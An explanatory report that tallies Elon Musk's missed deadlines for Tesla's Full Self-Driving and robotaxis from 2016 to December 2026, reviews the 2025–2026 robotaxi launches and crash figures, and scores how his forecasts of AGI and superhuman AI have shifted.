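# Elon Musk's missed Full Self-Driving deadlines and the credibility of his AGI forecasts

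## What Musk promised about self-driving, 2016 to early 2024

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, has predicted since 2013 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. He usually gave a date, and nearly every one passed with a human still responsible for the driving. Since 2024 he has also predicted AI smarter than any human within a year or two, and commentators cite his record on cars as a reason to give his AI forecasts less weight. Whether they are right depends first on what he promised about cars, how firmly he promised it, and how far off he was. Tesla delivered late and far less than he promised, but it has run some cars with nobody supervising inside since January 2026.

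### Terms

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driving software that Tesla has sold for customers' cars since 2016. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised) because the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. Autopilot is an older, cheaper Tesla product meant mainly for highways. Driving is unsupervised when no one in the car is responsible for watching it, although remote staff may still help.

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human supervises. At Level 3, it drives itself in some conditions, but a human has to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Software can become very good and still be Level 2, because the level depends on who has to watch the road. A reader quoted in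 CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* applies the label "L2++" to a system that often manages the driving in good weather but may need a human to take over at any moment, sometimes without warning. FSD in customers' cars remains at Level 2.

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. With a capital letter, Robotaxi is Tesla's own ride service.

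### The promises and their dates

| Date said | What Musk promised | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | "Complete autonomy" in less than two years | Mid-2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; no such drive took place |
| February 2019 | FSD "feature complete" | End of 2019 | Missed; a limited beta came in October 2020 |
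| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed; Tesla had no robotaxi service that year |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | FSD more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Missed |
| April 2022 | A robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals in volume production | 2024 | Missed |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the United States | End of 2022 | Partly met; the beta reached all North American buyers, supervised |
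| July 2023 | Full self-driving without human supervision | End of 2023 | Missed |

Musk made the June 2016 forecast at Recode's Code conference. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying Bloomberg's report, quotes him as calling autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", with regulators likely to need at least another year after the technology was ready. He had made a similar claim in December 2015, when Fortune (2015) quoted him saying that Tesla had "all the pieces" and only had to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments. In January 2016 he went further, saying that within two years an owner could summon a car from across the country and that it would charge itself along the way.

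The coast-to-coast drive was the easiest of these promises to check. Musk felt "pretty good about this goal", a demonstration drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk* (2016). Tesla confirmed when it published its 2017 results that the drive had never happened, and The Drive's *Tesla Still Planning Coast-To-Coast Autonomous Drive* reported that the company now planned it for 2018. Musk then estimated "three months, six months at the outside", as quoted in Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, a timeline of his forecasts up to April 2019.

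In 2019 much of the confusion came from the phrase "feature complete." Musk told the podcast of ARK Invest, an investment firm with a large Tesla holding, that the cars would reach that point that year. He said a Tesla would find its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination without an intervention. "That is not a question mark," he said. Fortune (2019) took him to mean a car that could drive with no human present. Electrek's *Tesla’s Self-Driving system is coming by the end of the year* (2019), covering the same interview, reported that the driver would still have to watch. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk* (2019) printed more of the answer, in which Musk warned that people "extrapolate" the phrase to mean a car that works perfectly and needs no observation.

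In February 2019, "feature complete" had sounded like a finished product, but Musk weakened its meaning over the next eleven months. On an earnings call that year, he described a car that could get from home to work "most likely without interventions", still under supervision. Electrek (2020) reported that Tesla missed the deadline even for its early-access testers. By the end of January 2020, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk*, the phrase meant only that the car had "some chance" of making the trip without help, and it "doesn't mean features are working well", which is close to a description of a test version.

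The robotaxi promise was harder to reinterpret. At an investor event in April 2019, Musk set out three steps, which Dennin quotes in full. Tesla would be feature complete by the end of 2019. By the second quarter of 2020, it would be confident that people in the car did not need to touch the wheel or look out of the window. By the end of 2020, regulators in at least some places would begin to agree. On that schedule, Musk felt "very confident" of having robotaxis in 2020, and CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* gives the number as more than a million. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes* (2019) quotes him as saying they would operate "with no-one in them".

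Tesla expected its customers to supply most of the million robotaxis. In a passage quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019), Musk reasoned that Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving on the road within a year, and that owners could add theirs to a ride-hailing network through an app. A very large number of robotaxis could therefore appear almost at once, but only if the software worked. Tesla put the gross profit at $30,000 a year per car. "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," Musk said of some of the figures in the presentation.

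After 2019 Musk pushed his deadlines back about a year at a time. In July 2020 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that Tesla was "very close" to Level 5. Slashdot's *Musk Says Tesla Is 'Very Close' To Developing Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, which carries Bloomberg's text, pointed out that he had made the claim for years and that Tesla still required drivers to be fully attentive. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research tools to investors and has compiled his predictions about Tesla, traces the promise of better-than-human reliability to the earnings call of 27 January 2021. On the first-quarter call of 2022, Musk promised a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in volume production by 2024 (The Next Web, 2022). That August he said he hoped to have self-driving in wide release by December. In July 2023 he told the same AI conference by video that Tesla was again "very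 close", this time to driving without human supervision. The Autopian (2023) counted this as the tenth time he had predicted full autonomy for the current year or the next.

### The hardware claim and the 2016 video

Buyers had reason to take the early dates seriously because Tesla told them their cars already had the necessary equipment. On 19 October 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that every car leaving its factory would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a safety level substantially above a human driver's. The equipment consisted of eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer with more than 40 times the power of the previous one. Musk told reporters that all the new cars had Level 5 capability, according to Fehrenbacher's (2016) *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*. The self-driving option would cost $8,000, as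 reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *All new Teslas will come with self-driving hardware, Musk says*.

Musk cautioned on the same call that validating the software and getting regulatory approval would take "some time". The new cars also temporarily lacked automatic emergency braking, lane holding and active cruise control, which the old ones had. Michael Harley, an analyst at the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, said fitting such hardware was "actually not a challenge", as it was essentially a collection of cameras, sensors, radars and processors. Nobody could test whether the hardware was sufficient until the software existed. By April 2019 Tesla was presenting investors with a new self-driving chip of its own design, which casts doubt on the idea that the 2016 cars already had all they needed.

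Tesla also released a video that month of a Model X driving through streets to the company's headquarters and parking. It opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Musk promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath about how his team had made the video, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. According to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Musk had asked for the demonstration, and the team used 3D mapping on a route chosen in advance. Drivers took over during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with no driver.

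Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system" and did not show what a production car could do at the time. Reuters called the video "staged", which is fair. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive*, writes that an engineer told a court the video was "doctored", which goes beyond the testimony that Reuters quoted. A car did drive the route, after preparation and failed attempts that Tesla did not mention. The video matters for judging Musk's forecasts because the caption and the tweet concerned what a Tesla could do in October 2016, whereas a missed date can be an honest mistake about the future.

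### Counting the misses

Musk made at least 19 public predictions about Tesla's self-driving technology between January 2016 and January 2024. By their deadlines, 18 had failed and one, about the wide release of 2022, had partly come true. One of the 18 may not belong in the count, since it was about whether other carmakers would see the value of licensing FSD.

Hudson Labs has a broader list of 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla from February 2019 to May 2026, on everything from deliveries to batteries. Each is judged only by whether it came true by its deadline. Forty-seven of them date from January 2022 or earlier. Two of those have deadlines that have not arrived, and one depends on a production figure that Tesla never published separately. Of the remaining 44, 8 came true on time. Eleven of the 44 concern autonomy or robotaxis, and one of those came true on time. On 12 October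 2020, Musk said that a limited FSD beta would come out eight days later, on 20 October, and it did. Of the other 33 predictions, 7 came true on time, which is a better rate, but eleven autonomy cases are too few to draw much from the difference.

The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 posts and public comments that Musk made over 15 years and found 602 business goals across all his companies, according to NDTV. He met about 19 percent on time and 35 percent late or not at all; 33 percent were impossible to verify and 13 percent were not yet due. Of the goals with a clear result, he achieved roughly one in three on time. More than 60 of the goals concerned autonomy and robotaxis, The Daily Beast reports. The proportion he achieves has fallen since 2015. He has been making more promises, but FlowingData (2026) notes that the number he achieves each year has barely changed in the past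 five years.

Many entries in these totals are repeats, because Hudson Labs scores every revised deadline as a new prediction. Tesla's Battery Day of September 2020, for example, accounts for three misses. The coast-to-coast drive had deadlines at the end of 2017, in August 2018 and at the end of 2019. All ten autonomy predictions that Hudson Labs lists as missed required software that could drive without a supervisor, so they are closer to one mistaken belief repeated ten times than to ten independent errors. The repetition is still relevant to judging Musk as a forecaster, because each time he renewed the promise, he knew the previous deadline had passed unmet and still set a short one.

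Hudson Labs also grades strictly. It counts Tesla's 2020 deliveries as a miss because the company delivered 499,550 cars against a forecast of more than 500,000. It interprets "feature complete" as a promise of unsupervised driving, which is more than Musk said he meant. By his own looser definition, the October 2020 beta might count as feature complete about ten months late, which would still be a miss but a much smaller one.

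Musk often made the public launch conditional on regulators' approval, and in April 2020 he called it "the big unknown" for robotaxis. Waiting for approval is not a good excuse for the delays, because Tesla did not have a finished system that lacked only a permit. Hudson Labs points out that FSD still needed supervision for technical reasons. The second of the three steps from April 2019 depended on Tesla's own confidence that nobody had to watch, not on regulators, and Tesla still tells FSD drivers to watch. Tesla was more careful on its website than Musk was. In 2019 the company wrote there that unsupervised use was "dependent on achieving reliability far in excess of human drivers", with billions of miles of experience to demonstrate it, and gave no date.

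One of Musk's earliest forecasts was more accurate than those that followed. In October 2014 he gave 2023 as the year when a person could get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at the destination. Tesla's customers still cannot do that. But if the unsupervised cars of January 2026 count as a rough equivalent, his forecast of nine years was two or three years too short, while his June 2016 forecast of less than two years was more than seven years too short. 2023 should not be treated as his settled view at the time, though, because CarAdvice's *Elon Musk:: full self-driving technology is two years away* reports that late in 2014 he also expected highly autonomous cars, far safer than human drivers, to be ready for market by 2020. Even so, by December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, which moved the date from 2023 to 2017 in fourteen months. Tesla launched Autopilot in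 between, and quick progress on highways may have persuaded him that the rest of driving would progress as quickly.

### Musk's own account

Musk has acknowledged missing deadlines. "Sometimes I am not on time, but I get it done," he told investors in April 2019. Three years later, Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, asked him about the repeated failures. Hetzner quotes his reply, "I don’t want to blow your mind, but I’m not always right." In 2023 Musk called himself the "boy who cried FSD". Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) reports that he has described himself as pathologically optimistic but maintains that he delivers in the end, "which is the important thing".

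This defence has some merit, especially for factories and cars. On the Hudson Labs list, Tesla's Berlin factory opened in March 2022 instead of 2021, and the Model S Plaid arrived about six months late. The Cybertruck pickup came two years late, cost $60,990 instead of the promised $39,900, and had a range of about 340 miles at best instead of more than 500. Self-driving has been delayed much longer, and someone who bought a Tesla in 2016 expecting it to drive itself may well have sold the car by now. The defence also sets no date for "in the end", so no delay could prove it wrong.

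Tesla's lawyers offered a different defence after investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timetable for autonomous cars. The lawyers argued that his statements were "corporate puffery", the kind of vague optimism companies often express. A federal judge agreed and dismissed the case in September 2024, but let the investors file again.

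## What Tesla delivered, from the 2024 Cybercab reveal to December 2026

In October 2024, the month after the judge dismissed the investors' case, Musk set new deadlines. He presented the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at a film studio in Burbank, California, where 20 prototypes drove guests around the outdoor sets. He said unsupervised FSD would come to Texas and California in 2025 and Tesla would be building the Cybercab before 2027. Two weeks later he told investors to expect volume production in 2026, with a target of at least 2 million Cybercabs a year. In January 2025 he promised unsupervised paid rides in Austin that June.

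### The Austin launch and the rest of 2025

Tesla opened a supervised ride service in Austin on 22 June 2025. The service had about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and each carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who could stop it. Riders needed an invitation, and most of the first ones promoted Tesla's products or stock online. Many posted videos of trouble-free trips. Other videos showed cars entering the wrong lane, braking for no visible reason and letting passengers out in intersections. Within a day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had contacted Tesla about them. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought it "awfully early" for so many videos of poor driving, while Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the car had handled the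 situations very well.

Three weeks after the launch, a monitor had to stop a Tesla that tried to drive over a railway crossing as a locomotive approached. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, an enthusiast for the service, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the car "did not see that". He still called the service an "amazing opportunity" and wanted Tesla to add cars to the ten or so in use.

That same month, Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) notes that he repeated the forecast on the same call. By October he had cut it to eight to ten metropolitan areas, with no monitors in large parts of Austin, according to a summary of that quarter's call by VectorShift, a software company. In December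 he said the monitors would be gone in three weeks, a claim that Electrek (2025) called "a big if". Tesla missed both the July and October forecasts. At the end of the year it was serving Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and every paying passenger still rode with a Tesla employee.

### Expansion in 2026

Passengers in Austin first rode without a monitor on 22 January 2026, about three weeks after the 2025 deadline for Texas, but the service was still only a trial. In March, Electrek found only one car running without a monitor (*Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car*, 2026). Tesla opened unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston on 18 April, but by June it still had only 14 unsupervised cars, according to Electrek. By then Musk had cut his goal for Austin from 500 cars to about 60 and said that faster growth would have to wait for version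 15 of the FSD software.

The service grew in the second half of the year. Tesla started unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in early September it began selling rides in the Cybercab, which had gone into production in April. Robotaxi Tracker, which crowd-sources ride logs, found no monitor on any of 170 Austin trips in 54 cars over two weeks in September, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November, and was then running rides without monitors in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida.

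Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas when Cybercab rides began, 45 of them Cybercabs. On 4 December the state's register listed 1,958, made up of 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys. Registered cars are allowed to drive themselves, but some may not be carrying passengers. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* uses Robotaxi Tracker's count to put the working fleet across all cities at a little over 1,300.

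Austin's service area covers 689 square miles after an extension at the start of December, while those in Orlando and Tampa cover about 25 each. The Austin figure may overstate the area served, because some users have found parts of the zone where they cannot order a car. In October, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) described cars that kept to slower routes, largely stayed off highways and avoided the harder parts of town.

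Musk told the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 that Tesla also planned to sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public that month. The car costs $29,990, needs a $299 monthly software subscription and will drive only inside set zones, according to Levin in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. Musk said Tesla had not finished the software an owner would need to rescue a stuck Cybercab, and expected it in "a week or two". Tesla has kept its October 2024 promise to start production, but the 1,224 cars registered are far short of 2 million a year.

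### How far the cars have driven

Tesla's figures for unsupervised driving differ mainly because the total was growing so quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 miles in July and 1 million on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Lambert's "nearly 2 million", published on 21 October, covered driving only to the end of September. Another Tesla figure from October was 3.3 million, and on 2 December the company announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles.

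Kothari could not tell whether the 10 million miles included rides with a human supervisor or testing before paid service began. The difference could matter a great deal, because Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, gives the paid total to the end of June, and only about a sixth of those miles could have been unsupervised. But the later figures are consistent without any supervised miles. In its best week up to mid-October, the driverless fleet covered 558,000 miles, or about 80,000 a day. By early December it covered about 230,000 a day, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. If the rate rose steadily in between, the fleet added between 6 and 7 million miles, taking its total from 3.3 million to roughly 10 million. So the latest figure is probably a count of driverless miles, though all the numbers come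 from Tesla and some of the miles may have been driven empty.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 and had driven 271.3 million such miles since 2020, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Musk said in October that the race "was never a real contest", after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin by 438,000 miles a week to 406,000. Lambert objected that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average, and that Waymo drove seven times as far as Tesla nationwide.

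That gap has since narrowed. Tesla's December rate comes to about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo's spring average was about 2.4 times that, and Waymo has probably grown since. Tesla also passed Waymo on the Texas register in November. Its eight zones total about 1,600 square miles, more than the 1,400 that Electrek gave for Waymo in June, but a company can serve a large zone with few cars. Tesla is now a serious competitor in Texas, but nationally it remains behind Waymo, which was already carrying passengers without drivers in 2020.

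### Safety

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin in the first eight months, or about one every 57,000 miles by Fortune's (2026) calculation, with monitors aboard. Critics compared this with a human rate of about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which is unfair to Tesla because companies must report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. One of Tesla's reports, for instance, concerned a Model Y that hit a fixed object at 9 mph. By one estimate, the human rate including unreported crashes is nearer one per 200,000 miles, which is still lower than Tesla's. The mileage was also an extrapolation, and Tesla was withholding its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026) that February, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely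 to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

Tesla claims a much better record for its driverless cars. In July its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla later extended the claim to the period from 22 January to 18 October, reporting no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting (新浪汽车, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会*).

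The crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA are harder to reconcile with this. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes up to September, one of which put someone in hospital. Tesla may mean only injuries that its cars caused, since that is how the Chinese report words the claim. The distinction matters for the two driverless cases from June 2026, in which EVwire reported that the Tesla was standing still and another driver caused the collision.

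There have been too few crashes to tell with much confidence whether the cars are becoming more or less safe. Motorhead argues that they are becoming less safe, because 15 of the 24 crashes happened in August and September, but the fleet was also driving much further in that period. In September, after a bad August, it covered almost a million miles and had six crashes, or about one per 160,000 miles, compared with about one per 80,000 for the whole driverless period.

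The same reports describe five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, but Motorhead accepts that it still qualifies if a remote driver takes over afterwards. The crashes do show that some of Tesla's cars still need a person to drive them when they get stuck.

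NHTSA is still auditing how Tesla certified that a car with no steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not decided whether to grant the petition.

Customers' cars have a separate, much larger crash record. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The total was a record, but it includes Autopilot as well as FSD, and more people are using the software. Tesla counted 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in mid-2026, up 56 percent in a year. A human was responsible for supervising every one of these cars, so the figures cannot be used to judge how safe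 the robotaxis are.

Waymo has far more driverless experience. Waymo (2026) reports that over 220 million miles, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Like Tesla's, this is a company's assessment of itself, but it covers enough miles to measure serious injuries. Tesla's 10 million miles are too few to measure the rate of deaths, which are rare per mile among human drivers too.

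### What remains undelivered

No Tesla customer can yet let an ordinary Tesla drive unsupervised. Electrek reported that Musk, earlier in 2026, expected this in the fourth quarter at the earliest. On 21 October, Elluswamy moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 and described a narrower feature than the one Tesla had been selling since 2016. Owners would add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that service operates. Mehrotra (2026) notes in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* that Tesla has not explained how much owners would earn or who would insure the cars. The plan resembles the 2019 idea of a ride-hailing network of owners' cars more than a car that takes its owner anywhere.

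Musk also promised unsupervised driving in California in 2025, but Tesla still puts a safety driver in every Bay Area car. Lambert says this is because Tesla is unwilling to give the state the data California requires for anything above Level 2.

Even approval for the supervised software abroad has slipped. In January 2026 Musk forecast that Europe and China would approve FSD in February, although regulators control the date. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that in December he was hoping for both approvals that month.

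Two larger promises are due by 31 December 2026. Musk said that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously by then, and that driverless Teslas would cover between a quarter and half of the country. "Millions" means at least 2 million cars, and Tesla would have about a thousandth of that even if every robotaxi on the Texas register were in service. Texas and Florida together have about a sixth of the US population, so Tesla would fall short of a quarter even if it served all of both states. It is therefore unlikely to meet either promise. A million robotaxis, first promised for 2020, is now one of the targets in the pay package that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025.

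### How much longer it took

The table compares these delays by stretch factor, which is the actual wait divided by the promised wait. A factor of 1 means Musk was on time, and a factor of 2 means the wait was twice as long as he said. For unmet promises, the table counts the wait up to early December 2026, so those factors will keep rising.

| Promise | Promised wait | Actual wait | Stretch factor |
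|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019: a robotaxi service by the end of 2020 | 1.7 years | 6.8 years, to the first rides without a monitor | 4 |
| April 2019: a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | 1.7 years | 7.6 years so far | At least 4.5 |
| April 2022: a robotaxi without a wheel or pedals in production by the end of 2024 | 2.7 years | 4 years, to the start of production | 1.5 |
| October 2024: Cybercab production by the end of 2026 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years, to the start of production | 0.7 |
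| January 2025: unsupervised rides in Austin in June | 5 months | About 12 months | 2.4 |
| July 2025: rides for half the US population by the end of the year | 5 months | 16 months so far | At least 3 |

The factors of 4 and 2.4 measure the wait for the first small service, not for the fleet that Musk had promised. Two months after that service began, Electrek could find only one unsupervised car in it. The result also depends on what counts as delivery. If the monitored launch of June 2025 counts, Tesla met the January 2025 promise on time. If delivery means an Austin service that normally runs without monitors, the wait lasted until about September 2026 and the factor is nearly 4.

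Musk's most accurate forecast was the Cybercab's production date, which depended on building a car and a factory. The promises that depended on unsupervised driving software took at least twice as long to fulfill as he said. The drop from 4 to 2.4 might mean that his forecasts improved as the technology got closer, but the 2.4 figure comes from a promise about a single city, made only five months ahead.

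## Musk's forecasts of AGI and how their dates moved

It is much harder to tell whether an AI qualifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI) than whether a robotaxi has a human supervisor inside. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. IBM's definition, which appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), requires AI to "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". An AI could meet the first definition years before it met IBM's. Musk's forecasts are even harder to score because he has changed both what he is predicting and the date.

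### Four different claims

Musk has forecast four milestones that differ in difficulty: AGI, AI smarter than any one human, AI that is superhuman at anything digital, and AI smarter than all humans together.

In April 2024 Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed Musk on X. According to Quartz, Musk treated AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human". That standard is higher than the usual one, since a system could do most intellectual work as well as a competent professional and still be less smart than the smartest person.

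His more common phrase, "smarter than any one human", has at least two meanings. AI might surpass each person in overall ability, or it might surpass the best specialist at every task. A system with far more knowledge than any person could meet the first standard but fail the second because it makes odd mistakes.

"Anything digital" leaves out physical work, so the claim is narrower than some definitions of AGI. It is also more demanding, because AI would have to beat people at every kind of computer work.

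Musk has given several versions of his claim that AI will surpass all humans combined. He told Tangen that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed all humans, and also spoke of AI smarter than the "machine-augmented human collective", meaning everyone working together with the help of computers. In 2026 he referred to "the sum of human intelligence". Total AI computing could pass some estimate for all human brains long before any system could do what eight billion cooperating people can do.

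### The forecasts in order

| Date said | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed on the stricter reading |
| April 2024 | AI exceeding all humans together | About 2029 | Open |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Missed |
| Reported December 2025 | AGI from his company xAI | Possibly 2026 | Unlikely |
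| March 2026 | AGI from Tesla, among other companies | None | Cannot be scored |
| July 2026 | AI exceeding "the sum of human intelligence" | About 2031 | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI exceeding humans in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

Musk said in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

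He was much more optimistic when he spoke to Tangen two years later. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Musk called this a guess and explained it by the growth in hardware. He said that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing tenfold at least every nine months, and that there were many software breakthroughs as well. Elsewhere in the conversation he less exactly put AGI "probably in the next year. Like within two years", which would allow until April 2026. He expected AI to exceed all humans in five years.

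A month later, Logan Kilpatrick, the head of product at Google AI Studio, asked how long it would be until AGI, and Musk answered "Next year," this time without hedging.

As 2025 ended, Musk made a forecast about his own company, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, reported that he thought xAI could reach AGI within a couple of years and maybe as soon as 2026. This forecast is weaker than his earlier ones because it gives 2026 only as a possibility, but it is more specific because another company's success would not fulfill it.

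Musk then declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity", a term for the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or predict. In March he wrote that Tesla would be among the companies that create AGI, and probably the first to do so in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", according to Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026). He meant Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He gave no deadline, so no one can show that the prediction is late.

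In July he returned to his longest-range forecast, telling The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years" (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). This was more cautious than the 2024 version, which said "will probably".

Musk made his firmest forecast on 31 August 2026, in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. He wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning any task that involves no physical work. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) lists coding, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling among the fields he had in mind, though it took the list from a summary circulating on X. The newspaper also says that AI would "match or exceed" human ability,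 which is a weaker claim than Musk's because AI that only matched humans would not be superhuman.

In September he replied to François Chollet, a computer scientist who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every scientific discipline would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk thought this too conservative. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports that he expected AI to exceed humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Taken literally, "all fields" includes the physical work he had excluded three weeks earlier, but he may have meant only fields of science, the subject of Chollet's prediction. He also allowed himself an extra year, which he had not done in his August post.

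### How far the dates moved

Musk moved his date for AGI earlier before he moved it later. Between 2022 and April 2024 he brought it three or four years closer, from 2029 to the end of 2025. Morris (2024) noted the change in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* and reported Musk's view that microchip shortages were easing. Musk changed the date in both directions, as a forecaster should when the evidence changes, so it looks less like a promise he cannot keep than it would if he had only postponed it. The 2025 date still proved too early.

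The near-term date moved 24 months later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, in the roughly 29 months between April 2024 and the end of August 2026. The wait Musk predicted therefore shrank by only 5 months, from about 21 months to 16. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2034, but two forecasts are far too few to support that as a prediction.

The two forecasts also concern different things. Marcus writes that Musk essentially just "quietly push[ed] back the date", which is roughly right about the timing but ignores the change in wording. If "smarter" refers to overall ability, the new claim that AI will beat people at every digital task is more ambitious than the old claim that it will be smarter than any one human, and this accounts for some of the 24-month shift. If "smarter" means better than every specialist at everything, the new claim is easier because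 it leaves out physical skill, and the real delay is more than 24 months.

In April 2024, Musk forecast that AI would exceed all humans in five years. In July 2026, he again said it was five years away, which moved the date from 2029 to 2031. He has not withdrawn the 2029 forecast, and it could still be met.

If AI first becomes smarter than any one human at the end of 2027, the wait from Musk's April 2024 forecast will have been about 45 months instead of 21. That is a stretch factor of a little over 2, by the same measure used for the car promises. It would still be earlier than the 2029 date Musk gave in 2022.

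### Scoring the forecasts that have expired

Musk's May 2024 forecast of AGI "next year" is the easiest to judge. In December 2025, he was still describing AGI as something for xAI to achieve in the future. Gizmodo counted the forecast as wrong, and it was also wrong by Musk's own demanding definition of AGI.

Musk's forecast that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 is more open to argument. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was a gold-medal score, far beyond most adults, but neither model solved the sixth problem, which a few of the students did. Leading models' answers also covered more of medicine, law and history than any single person's could, but they sometimes included invented facts, a failing Marcus still listed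 in September 2026.

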